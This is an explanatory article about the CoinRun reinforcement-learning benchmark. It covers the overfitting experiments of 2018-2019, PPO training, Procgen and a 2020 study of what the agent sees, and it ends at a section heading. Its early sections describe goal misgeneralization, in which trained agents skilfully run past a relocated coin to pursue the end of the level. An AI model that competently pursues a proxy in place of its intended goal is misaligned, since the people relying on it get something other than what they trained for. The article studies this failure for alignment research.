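# CoinRun: from a test of overfitting to the standard example of goal misgeneralization

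## The game, the agents and two kinds of test

CoinRun is a platform game that OpenAI released in 2018 for research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act through trial, error and reward. The player runs and jumps through a level from left to right and picks up a single coin. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) explain that they built it because most researchers at the time trained and tested their agents (the programs that play) on the same levels, and so could not tell whether an agent had learned the game or memorized the maps. OpenAI's announcement of the game, also titled *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, compares this practice to testing on the training set, a basic error elsewhere in machine learning.

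CoinRun was designed to expose poor generalization, but it is now better known as an example of a different kind of poor generalization, which its designers did not set out to measure. In every training and test level, the coin lies at the far right-hand end, so an agent that goes for the coin collects the same reward as one that merely goes right. The designers described the coin's position as one of the rules of the game and varied the terrain, the hazards and the length of the levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), first circulated in 2021, and found that otherwise competent agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

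### A level of CoinRun

The character starts at the far left of the level, and the coin is at the far right. Between them are stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms, all of which kill the character on contact. Collecting the coin earns a fixed reward, and nothing else is rewarded, including moving right or staying alive. An episode, meaning one attempt at one level, ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. According to Cobbe and colleagues, an optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level.

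In the levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin also sits next to a wall that closes off the level, so the wall is a third possible goal for an agent. Reaching the wall earns no reward and doesn't end the level. This hardly matters in ordinary play, because a character that reaches the wall has already touched the coin.

A generator builds every level from a numeric seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are 2³² seeds, so researchers can produce as many levels as they like and know exactly how many an agent has trained on. For each level, the generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal probability. The difficulty affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The distance to the coin therefore varies a good deal between levels, but the coin's place relative to the rest of the level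 stays the same.

The CoinRun designers' 2019 paper also contains a harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins placed at random across larger levels, where the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. They trained separate agents for that game and tested them on more of its levels. They did not test an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun with a coin in an unfamiliar place.

The agent sees the game as a 64 by 64 pixel colour image, centred on the character, that shows only part of the level. The coin is usually off the screen when a level starts, so even an agent that sought only the coin would have to run right to find it. For much of each episode, it would look the same as an agent that ran right and ignored the coin.

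### How an agent learns to play

A CoinRun agent is a neural network that takes the current picture as input and produces two outputs. The policy, or actor, gives a probability for each action, such as running right or jumping, and the program draws the next action from those probabilities. The value function, or critic, gives a single number that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 for each step of delay, and the coin is the only source of reward, so this number is in effect the estimated chance of getting the coin, reduced according to how long that will take. If an agent is certain to reach a coin 100 steps away, the correct estimate is about 0.90 of the full reward.

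The critic is used only in training. During play, the policy (the actor) alone determines what the character does, and its actions may not lead to the states the critic rates highest. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the actor and critic share the layers that process the image and have separate layers on top.

The main CoinRun experiments train their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between playing and updating. In the first CoinRun experiments 256 copies of the game ran side by side, and the current policy played 256 steps in each, which makes 65,536 steps per round. The method then gives every action in this batch a score, its advantage, which estimates how much better things went after the action than the critic had predicted. The calculation starts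 from the surprise at a single step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received at that step, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor, 0.999. An action's advantage is the surprise at its own step plus the surprises at later steps, each multiplied by a further factor of γλ, where λ is 0.95 in CoinRun. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also corrects the critic's estimates.

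PPO also limits how far one round can change the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. The method maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the agent jumped in some situation where the policy gave jumping a probability of 0.50, and the jump turned out well. The formula rewards raising that probability to 0.60 and offers nothing for going further in the same round. Schulman and colleagues introduced the limit so that the method could make several passes over one batch of play without wrecking the policy. CoinRun agents make three passes per batch, and a full training run of 256 million steps comes to about 3,900 rounds.

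In CoinRun, the reward r is zero at every step until the character touches the coin. When the coin is still 100 steps away, its reward contributes directly to the advantage with a weight of only about half a per cent. A well-timed jump over a saw therefore gets nearly all its credit from the critic, whose estimate is higher after the landing than before the jump. The critic learns from where the reward has appeared before, which in training was always at the right-hand end.

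These formulas don't refer to coins. In training, the agent gets a reward when the character touches the coin, which is also when it reaches the end of the level. A policy that reliably gets there earns the full reward, whichever feature of the place it depends on. More generally, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which setting training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, including the parameters' random starting values.

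### Unseen levels and changed levels

Cobbe and colleagues measured generalization by training an agent on a fixed set of levels, then testing it, without further training, on unseen levels from the same generator. This is a same-distribution test. The generalization gap is the agent's success rate on its training levels minus its success rate on the unseen ones. A large gap is a sign that the agent has overfitted, meaning it has learned details of its training levels that do not carry over to new ones.

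In the instructions for the released code, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues write that the test levels come from "the set of all high difficulty levels", but in the paper they say that training and test levels come from the same distribution. If the instructions are literally right, the test levels were somewhat harder on average. What matters for the later dispute is that the coin was at the far right in either case. Even with millions of test levels, a same-distribution test cannot distinguish an agent that aims at the coin from one that aims at the end of the level, because the generator always puts the coin at the end.

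To separate the coin from the right-hand end of the level, an experimenter has to change something that the training generator never changes, which makes the test out-of-distribution. In the relocated-coin test of Langosco and colleagues, agents train with the coin at the right-hand end, then play levels where it lies at a random spot that the character can reach. The hazards, the controls and the reward for the coin stay the same. The right-hand end is a proxy, meaning that it goes with the reward throughout training but can be separated from it.

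An agent can fail such a test in two ways. Suppose the coin lies on a ledge halfway through a level. One agent misjudges its first jump and lands on a saw, or gets stuck in front of a crate until the 1,000 steps run out. It reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, which is a capability failure. Another agent gets past the saws and enemies, but it passes the ledge without touching the coin, runs on to the wall at the end and stays there. According to the captions of DeepMind's recordings of such agents, *coinrun videos*, these episodes end when time runs out, with a reward of zero.

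The second case is goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent in a setting it was not trained for, but uses that competence to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues called this an objective robustness failure in the 2021 version of their paper, and later adopted the present name from Shah and colleagues. "Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that their definition does not require the network to represent a goal, and both groups tried to make the behavioural idea exact with formal definitions.

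Goal misgeneralization also differs from the better-known problem of specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent exploits the mistake. CoinRun gives a reward only for reaching the coin, in both training and testing, so an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the same reward it was trained on.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two failures with a three-dimensional game in which an agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order and can learn the order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and kept losing points. They conclude that goal misgeneralization can do more damage than incompetence, since an agent that did nothing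 in that game would have lost few points. CoinRun has no negative rewards, so an agent that dies on a saw and one that runs past the coin both score zero. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to look at where the character ended up. This is not necessary in a same-distribution test, where practically every zero means that the character died or got stuck.

### Two versions of the game

The experiments use two versions of CoinRun that look much alike. The original 2018 version has two small squares in the upper left corner of the picture. Their shades show how fast the character is moving horizontally and vertically. A player needs to know the speed to time a jump, and a single still picture would not otherwise show it.

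The second version is part of Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 games with generated levels that OpenAI released in 2019. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes the suite. This version leaves out the velocity squares, and according to the paper their absence makes the game significantly more difficult. The coin is worth 10 points, so an average score of 8 means the agent got the coin in 80 per cent of its episodes.

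In their work on Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations masked to find out what score an agent could get trivially. It scored 5 out of 10 on CoinRun, which means it completed about half the levels without seeing the coin, the saws or the ground. They do not describe how it moved, but it probably just kept running right and jumping, which would be unlikely to work so well if the coin were not always in the same direction.

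The difference between the versions matters when researchers run an agent from one version in the other. The 2020 study of what an agent sees used the original game, while the 2021 levels with relocated coins came from the Procgen version. When the 2021 researchers ran the 2020 agent in their levels, the velocity squares were missing from the picture and the coin had also moved.

### The main experiments in order

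- 2018: Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, and compare their play on seen and unseen levels.
- 2019: Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues make the same kind of comparison on the Procgen version and 15 other games.
- 2020: Researchers use attribution, a way of assigning parts of a network's output to parts of its input or hidden layers, to study which objects affect a CoinRun agent's value estimate.
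- 2021: Langosco, Koch and colleagues run the relocated-coin test, and vary how often the coin is moved during training.
- 2022: The conference version of their paper includes a test in which the character can pass through the end wall.
- 2022: Shah and colleagues repeat the relocated-coin test and add an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level.
- 2023: A paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), tests an agent that goes on learning in the relocated-coin levels without receiving any reward information there.

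## The 2018 and 2019 benchmarks: measuring the gap between seen and unseen levels

Cobbe and colleagues also thought that testing agents on their own training levels took away the incentive to prevent overfitting. Techniques against overfitting had long been standard in other areas of machine learning but were less common in reinforcement learning. The researchers presumed that this was because the techniques offer no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same.

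OpenAI had already tried to measure generalization with a benchmark made from levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Agents trained on some levels and were tested on others, where they were allowed up to a million steps of extra practice. According to OpenAI's announcement of CoinRun, the agents did very well on the training levels but poorly on the test levels without the extra practice. Sonic also has a limited number of levels, and Cobbe and colleagues later wrote in the Procgen paper that agents struggled to generalize from so few, which made progress hard to measure.

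CoinRun is simpler than Sonic and doesn't share its shortage of levels. With enough levels and training, the designers' agents learned to play it almost perfectly. Because agents could learn the game, a poor score on unseen levels was a sign of too little variety in training or of a weak network.

### Nine agents and their training levels

In the main experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents that differed only in how many levels they could practise on. Eight had fixed sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 levels. The ninth had an unbounded set, with a new random level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets.

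All the agents trained for the same amount of time, so those with fewer levels saw each level more often. OpenAI's announcement gives an average episode length of 100 steps, so each agent would have played about 2.5 million episodes. An agent with 100 levels would have played each one about 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels about 160 times. Cobbe and colleagues write in the announcement that agents saw each level "thousands to millions of times", which is more than their own average implies. The ninth agent saw roughly two million levels, once each.

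After training, the researchers froze each network and ran it for 10,000 episodes on levels from its training set and 10,000 on unseen levels. The score is the percentage of levels in which the agent got the coin.

They ran the experiment with two kinds of convolutional network. Both pass small learned filters across the picture to pick out visual patterns. The smaller one, Nature-CNN, has three convolutional layers and comes from a 2015 paper on Atari games in the journal *Nature*. The deeper one, IMPALA-CNN, comes from a 2018 training system called IMPALA. It consists of residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The shortcut makes deep networks easier to train.

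The conflicting descriptions of the test levels come from two versions of the paper. In the earlier version, which matches the code's instructions, Cobbe and colleagues trained on levels of all three difficulties but tested only on high-difficulty ones, "to get a more discriminative signal". They describe a single distribution only in the final version, from July 2019. The scores below come from the earlier version, so part of each gap is due to harder test levels.

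| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 30.5% | 99.4% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 36.6% | 99.2% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% | 66.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 43.3% | 97.8% | 78.7% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 50.6% | 97.7% | 87.2% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 61.2% | 98.1% | 93.3% |
| 12,000 | 89.1% | 67.6% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
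| 16,000 | 89.2% | 70.3% | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| Unbounded | 90.9% | 77.2% | 98.1% | 95.5% |

With 100 training levels, Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN both solved more than 99 per cent of their training levels and about 30 per cent of the unseen hard levels. With 4,000, IMPALA-CNN was almost 37 percentage points ahead on the unseen levels. Nature-CNN also got worse at its training levels as their number grew, falling from 99 to 89 per cent, while IMPALA-CNN stayed at about 98. In addition to overfitting, Nature-CNN, the smaller network, seems to have had trouble playing a large variety of levels, even ones it had trained on.

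The last row of the table shows roughly how much the harder test levels contributed to the gap. An agent trained on unlimited levels never sees the same one twice, so it has no fixed training set to overfit. Even so, Nature-CNN scored 14 points lower on the test than in training, and IMPALA-CNN 2.6 points lower. These differences are probably due almost entirely to difficulty, so it is safer to compare each test score with the test score of the same network trained on unlimited levels. By that comparison, Nature-CNN with 16,000 levels was still about 7 points lower, and IMPALA-CNN was about 1 point lower, a difference not much larger than the variation between repeats.

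Cobbe and colleagues report substantial overfitting below 4,000 levels and noticeable overfitting even at 16,000. The 4,000 figure fits IMPALA-CNN better than Nature-CNN, whose test score rose another 20 points between 4,000 and 16,000 levels. Both networks needed many more levels than earlier work on transfer in reinforcement learning had used. The final version's charts of the same experiment start at 60 per cent, so the agents trained on few levels presumably scored much higher on the mixed test than the 30 per cent in the table. The gap was smaller there, but the researchers drew the same conclusions.

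### Narrowing the gap with 500 levels

Cobbe and colleagues then fixed the training set at 500 levels, where IMPALA-CNN had plenty of room to improve, and tried several ways of reducing the gap. In the announcement, they invited others to train on the same 500 levels so that their test scores would be directly comparable.

One way was to use a larger network. IMPALA-Large has five residual blocks, compared with three in IMPALA-CNN, and twice as many channels (separate filter outputs) in each layer. It generalized better, but even larger networks brought diminishing returns and took much longer to train.

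The other methods came mostly from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Cobbe and colleagues tested four of them on the original IMPALA-CNN:

- L2 regularization adds a penalty, w times the sum of the squares of the network's weights, to the quantity that training minimizes. This discourages large weights. The best value of w was 0.0001.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units during training, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. The best share was 10 per cent.
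- Data augmentation covered parts of each picture with rectangles of random sizes and colours.
- Batch normalization rescales the outputs of each convolutional layer according to their average and spread in the current batch of data.

Dropout, L2 regularization, data augmentation and batch normalization all improved play on unseen levels. Agents with dropout learned more slowly, so they were trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as the others, but dropout still helped less than L2 regularization. An agent that combined L2 regularization, augmentation and batch normalization did only slightly better than agents with one of them. The researchers suggest that the methods may address similar underlying causes, which would explain why combining them added little.

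Adding randomness to play worked better than any of these. The researchers did this in two ways. In the first, called ε-greedy action selection, the program replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one with probability ε at each step. The charts in the final version show an agent with ε at 0.075, which comes to seven or eight random actions in an episode of 100 steps. In the second, they raised the entropy bonus, an extra term in PPO that rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. If the policy gives each action a a probability p(a), the bonus is

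k × H, where H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

H is zero when the policy is certain of one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The standard CoinRun agent already used a bonus with k = 0.01, and the agent in the chart used k = 0.03. Both methods gave similar improvements. Combining either with the other regularization methods had little success, and the researchers could not explain why.

The agents with added randomness trained for longer, at 512 million steps, so the comparison with L2 regularization and augmentation is not quite even. The extra training probably does not explain their advantage. In the earlier version of the paper, Cobbe and colleagues note that the standard agent began to overfit at around 200 million steps and would have done slightly better on the test if stopped early. They also expect the benefit of randomness to vary between games, and cite experiments with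 generated mazes in which similar techniques often failed to prevent overfitting.

These methods changed the network, the picture it received or the way it chose actions, but none changed the levels. A smaller gap meant that the agent was better at reaching the end of unfamiliar levels.

### Scattered coins and random mazes

To check whether the overfitting was specific to CoinRun, the researchers repeated the experiment in two other games. In CoinRun-Platforms, the variant with several coins scattered across larger levels, each coin is worth 1 point and collecting all of them earns another 9. The episode ends when the agent collects every coin, dies or runs out of time. In RandomMazes, the agent has 500 steps to find a goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide. It sees only a 9 by 9 patch around itself.

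To explore such levels well, an agent needs to remember where it has been, so Cobbe and colleagues added an LSTM, a network layer that carries information from one time step to the next. Ordinary CoinRun agents in these experiments had no such memory. Because CoinRun-Platforms is much harder, its agents also trained for 2 billion steps.

The agents overfitted in both games. In CoinRun-Platforms, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on unseen ones. With 6,400 training levels, the averages were 11.7 and 11.4. The gap disappeared with unlimited levels, where there was no fixed set to overfit and the averages were 16.0 and 15.9. This game has no difficulty setting, so its test levels were no harder than its training levels. That supports the view that a difference in difficulty explains the remaining gap in the last row of the CoinRun table.

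Training scores in CoinRun-Platforms fell at first as the number of levels grew, to 10.4 points at 1,600 levels, and then rose again, whereas in supervised learning, performance on the training data generally gets worse as more data is added. The researchers attribute the rise to a varied set of levels working as a kind of curriculum, in which skills learned on easier levels help with harder ones. Agents needed even more variety to generalize in RandomMazes. Those trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 per cent of them but only 67 per cent of the unseen test mazes, and the gap nearly closed only when the training set had more than 100,000 mazes.

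Neither the paper nor its appendices report testing an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun in CoinRun-Platforms, which might have served as an early version of the relocated-coin test. The appendix lists separate training settings for each game, and Cobbe and colleagues' instructions for the code include a separate training command for CoinRun-Platforms, which uses an LSTM and runs more copies of the game in parallel.

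Such a test would also have been hard to interpret. An ordinary CoinRun agent had trained with the velocity squares, which the researchers left out of CoinRun-Platforms. It would also have faced larger levels with no memory of where it had been. If it had collected few coins, any of these changes, or its inability to retrace its steps, could have been the cause, so the result would not have shown that the agent wasn't pursuing coins.

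The agents that did train on CoinRun-Platforms could not succeed just by running right. Cobbe and colleagues trained one of them on unlimited levels until it stopped improving, after about 6 billion steps. It averaged 20 points per level, explored levels well, and its play seemed reasonably close to optimal. The same general training method can therefore produce agents that find coins in many places. This does not prove that such an agent aims at coins, because one that visited every platform would also collect them.

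### Procgen and the 500-level protocol

A single game could not show whether the same pattern held more widely. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), which announced the Procgen suite, acknowledges that CoinRun was probably "not fully representative" of the challenges agents face. CoinRun became the first of the suite's 16 games, and for each game the researchers now asked whether agents were learning a skill or memorizing particular routes.

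The Procgen paper's standard protocol follows the earlier CoinRun work. An agent trains with PPO on 500 levels for 200 million steps, and the researchers then measure its average score on unseen levels without further training. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because generalization begins to appear at about that number. They recommend an easier setting, with 200 levels and 25 million steps, for researchers with less computing power. The tests use the full range of levels within a setting, so the Procgen results don't have the difficulty mismatch found in the earlier CoinRun table.

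To combine scores from different games, the researchers put them all on a common scale:

normalized score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Here R is the agent's average score, R_max is roughly the highest score possible, and R_min is the score of the policy with masked observations. In CoinRun, R_max is 10 and R_min is 5, so an average score of 8 becomes a normalized score of 0.6. The normalization subtracts what an agent could achieve without looking at the screen, but an agent that sees obstacles and jumps over them on the way to the right-hand end still earns credit, whether or not it pays attention to the coin.

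The researchers also varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between seen and unseen levels. Larger networks again generalized better. Doubling or quadrupling the number of channels in IMPALA-CNN improved average performance on unseen levels, while the small Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn.

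In a further experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels and had to complete each level before moving on to the next, roughly as agents do in the older Atari games. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents had learned almost nothing that carried over. From training alone, they had appeared to be making good progress.

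None of the Procgen experiments moved the coin. Cobbe and colleagues list the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles as the features of CoinRun that vary from level to level. The paper also mentions two variants of the game. One, for studying exploration, is a single difficult level from the ordinary generator, on which the standard agent earned no reward after 200 million steps. The other, for studying memory, has a larger world, but the paper reports no results for it. The memory variant may not have lasted long, since EnvPool's *Procgen*, the documentation of a software library that runs many games in parallel, lists only easy, hard and exploration versions of CoinRun.

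Some other games in the suite are less predictable. In Jumper, a rabbit searches an open world for a carrot and may have to go up or down to find it, guided by an on-screen compass. In Ninja, the reward is a mushroom at the end of the level, much like the coin in CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues argue that to master any Procgen game, an agent must learn a policy that is robust to everything that varies between levels. That is reasonable, but CoinRun always puts the coin at the end of the level, so an agent can master the game without being robust to a change in the coin's position.

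### What the gap cannot detect

The following example illustrates this limit. It comes from analyzing the benchmark's design, not from the papers by Cobbe and colleagues. Suppose an agent trains on two ordinary levels, with the coin 80 steps away in one and 220 in the other, and then plays an unseen level with the coin 400 steps away.

We can compare three policies. The first looks for the coin, running right until it comes into view and then heading for it. The second runs right and jumps over whatever is in the way, but ignores the coin. The third has only memorized a sequence of moves for each training level. We assume for now that the first two are equally good at jumping and can clear every obstacle.

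| Level | Seeks the coin | Runs right | Replays memorized moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level, coin 80 steps away | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Training level, coin 220 steps away | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Unseen level, coin 400 steps away | 10 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| Generalization gap | 0 | 0 | 100 percentage points |

The gap exposes the third policy, which runs into the first saw that its memorized moves don't account for. Cobbe and colleagues set out to measure this failure, and the benchmark measures it well. But the gap is the same for the first two policies, even though only one of them pursues the coin.

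The same is true if the two policies are less skilled. Suppose neither can clear a wide chasm and the unseen level contains one. Both then score 10, 10 and 0, and both have a gap of 100 points. That gap comes from poor jumping and doesn't show where either policy was heading.

More generally, let C be the event that the character gets the coin and E the event that it reaches the right-hand end alive. On every level that the generator makes, C and E happen together, apart from the odd case in which the character touches the coin just short of the end. For any policy, the probability of C is therefore practically equal to the probability of E, on training levels and on unseen levels alike:

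gap = P(C on training levels) − P(C on unseen levels) ≈ P(E on training levels) − P(E on unseen levels)

So the success rate that Cobbe and colleagues report for getting the coin is also, almost exactly, the success rate for reaching the end of the level. Real policies would not match as neatly as those in the example. A policy that seeks the coin might move a little differently once the coin is on the screen, and so die slightly more or less often in the last few steps. But an experimenter could not identify the policies from a small difference in score, because a small difference in jumping skill could also cause it.

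The same argument applies to the improvements that the benchmark recorded. IMPALA-CNN's test score rose from 30 per cent with 100 training levels to 94 per cent with 16,000, so the agents had clearly become much better at crossing unfamiliar terrain. They may have stopped relying on memorized details and started either to look for the coin or to run right, and the score would have risen by about as much in either case.

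## The 2020 study of what the agent sees

A success rate records whether the agent got the coin, but not what it was responding to. In 2020, five researchers examined a trained CoinRun network to find out which objects it detects and how each one changes its estimate of success. They found that the network detects coins, which usually raise the estimate. They also noticed that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to the rise. They used this overlap to explain some puzzling results, but they do not report testing the agent with the coin elsewhere in a level.

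### The network and its failures

The researchers used the original version of the game, with the velocity squares. They trained their agent with PPO for around 2 billion steps, about eight times as long as Cobbe and colleagues trained their main agents, and gave it a newly generated level in every episode.

Their network was a simplified IMPALA-CNN with five convolutional layers. They removed the shortcuts that let information skip layers, but reducing the number of layers made the most difference. The parts that recognize objects were concentrated in the third layer of the smaller network, whereas in a deeper one they were spread over several layers, among features that were harder to understand. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later reused the five-layer design to analyze an agent that collects keys in the Procgen game Heist, and found that the smaller network could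 still master that game.

The CoinRun agent has no memory and chooses each action from a single picture. It failed about 1 level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a saw while the character was in the air. The agent steered too far to the right and couldn't avoid the saw when it came back into view. In another, the platform the character was going to land on went out of view below the picture, and the character fell short.

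### From a hidden layer to the value estimate

The researchers used attribution to find out which objects mattered. Their method works on any output of the network, including the policy's, but they concentrated on the value function.

The third convolutional layer has 32 channels, and each channel produces a number, called an activation, at every position in the picture. Let A(x) be all these activations for a picture x. The rest of the network, F, turns them into the value estimate, so V(x) = F(A(x)).

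A simple way to measure an activation's contribution is to multiply the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the estimate changes when the activation changes slightly. This goes wrong when the effect levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns the input no contribution, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0.

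Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole path from a baseline to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the path's length of 2 gives the input a credit of 1.

The 2020 researchers applied the method to the hidden layer and used a baseline in which every activation is zero:

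attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here α scales the activations from zero to their full strength, ∇F is the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each activation, and ⊙ multiplies each activation by its averaged gradient. The researchers approximated the integral with ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1. They describe a positive attribution as good news, because it raises the estimated chance of getting the coin, and a negative one as bad news.

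The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output. In the CoinRun network, F(0) was of the same order of magnitude as the average value estimate, so the attributions account for the difference between the current estimate and a fairly ordinary one.

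### Turning activations into objects

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, had already applied attribution to the hidden layers of a network that classifies photographs. This let them ask whether a detected floppy ear had helped the network recognize a Labrador, rather than whether the colour of one pixel had mattered. They also grouped activations that tend to occur together, since a person can't inspect tens of thousands of them separately. Their groups were different for each photograph, whereas the CoinRun researchers wanted one set for the whole game.

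They sampled a few thousand pictures from the agent's play and computed the attributions for each. They then arranged the results in a table M, with a row for every position in every picture and a column for each of the 32 channels. Non-negative matrix factorization looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and whose product is close to M:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a feature, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and W gives the strength of each feature at each position. Because the method can't handle negative numbers, the researchers put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows.

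Most of the features were close to a single channel. The researchers named them by looking at the patches of game images that activated them most strongly. When they used only four features, they got one for saws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for the character or an enemy moving right.

They also tried a technique that works well on image classifiers, in which a program adjusts random noise until it strongly activates a chosen feature. In CoinRun this produced only clouds of colour. The researchers thought this was because the game requires little visual ability. The network can recognize objects by small patterns of pixels, which works in the game but gives unpredictable results on other pictures.

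### Blinding the agent to saws

A feature that responds to saws may have little effect on how the agent plays, so the researchers removed features and counted the deaths. For a feature with direction v, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of the activations that lies along v and keeps the rest. Since the features were nearly single channels, this was almost the same as disconnecting one channel. They tested the original network and two edited ones on 10,000 levels each. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, according to what the character hit.

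| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several objects or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Without the saw feature, the agent was killed by saws about 34 times as often, but it handled everything else as well as before. Without the feature for enemies moving left, it was also killed more often by enemies moving right, which may be because enemies can turn around. The original network failed 73 levels in this test, or about 1 in 140, which is a little worse than the usual rate of 1 in 200 the researchers report.

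The edited agent was only partly blind to saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original agent died on them in 32.20 per cent of levels, so the edited agent must still have been detecting some saws in another way. Further edits could not remove more than about half of the ability to detect saws without damaging other abilities.

The policy also depends on the edited layer, so this test covers the agent's behaviour as well as its value estimate. It is good evidence that the agent uses the saw feature to avoid saws. The researchers do not report a similar edit for coins.

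### The diversity hypothesis

The researchers found interpretable features only in agents that had trained on many levels. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps were left. That agent's features picked out irrelevant objects in the background.

From this, the researchers formed the diversity hypothesis: interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training levels are varied enough at that level of abstraction. If the training levels vary little, a network can succeed by memorizing details and does not need general features. The researchers were less confident that variety is enough, since a feature also has to be useful for the task.

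To test the idea, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each. Two researchers separately judged eight features from each agent, without seeing how many levels it had trained on. The researchers checked whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. For each number of levels, the table shows the average success rate of the two agents and the average of the four sets of judgements.

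| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features judged interpretable | Lowest and highest judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.75% and 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.25% and 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10% and 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.75% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.75% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70% and 96.25% |

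All the agents completed more than 99 per cent of their training levels. Those trained on 100 levels completed 63 per cent of unseen levels, about twice the figure that Cobbe and colleagues reported for the same number of training levels. The new tests included levels of every difficulty, which probably explains much of the difference, though the networks also differed.

Success on unseen levels and the share of interpretable features rise together between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels. Below 1,000, success improves by 11 points while the share of interpretable features does not improve. The judges also disagreed widely about some agents. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge accepted 52.5 per cent of the features and the other accepted 8.75 per cent.

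The researchers acknowledged that the blinding in this experiment was incomplete, because the judges could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also acknowledged selection bias, because the judges stopped once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers called the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. The hypothesis may also need refining, because the technique that had produced clouds of colour still did not work when the researchers retrained the agent with generated artwork to make the pictures more varied.

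The researchers did not apply their hypothesis to the coin's position, but the same reasoning extends to it. Because that position never varies, training does not require a network to develop a coin feature that works elsewhere in a level. A judge would still have accepted a coin feature that raised the value estimate, since the game is about collecting a coin. But such a feature would have made equal sense in an agent that used the coin only as a sign that the level was nearly over.

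The researchers raised the open question of which distribution of levels to use when measuring generalization. They noted that showing how little CoinRun's visual patterns or rules vary would require levels from a wider class of games. They used the ordinary generator for their own tests.

### How the network responds to coins

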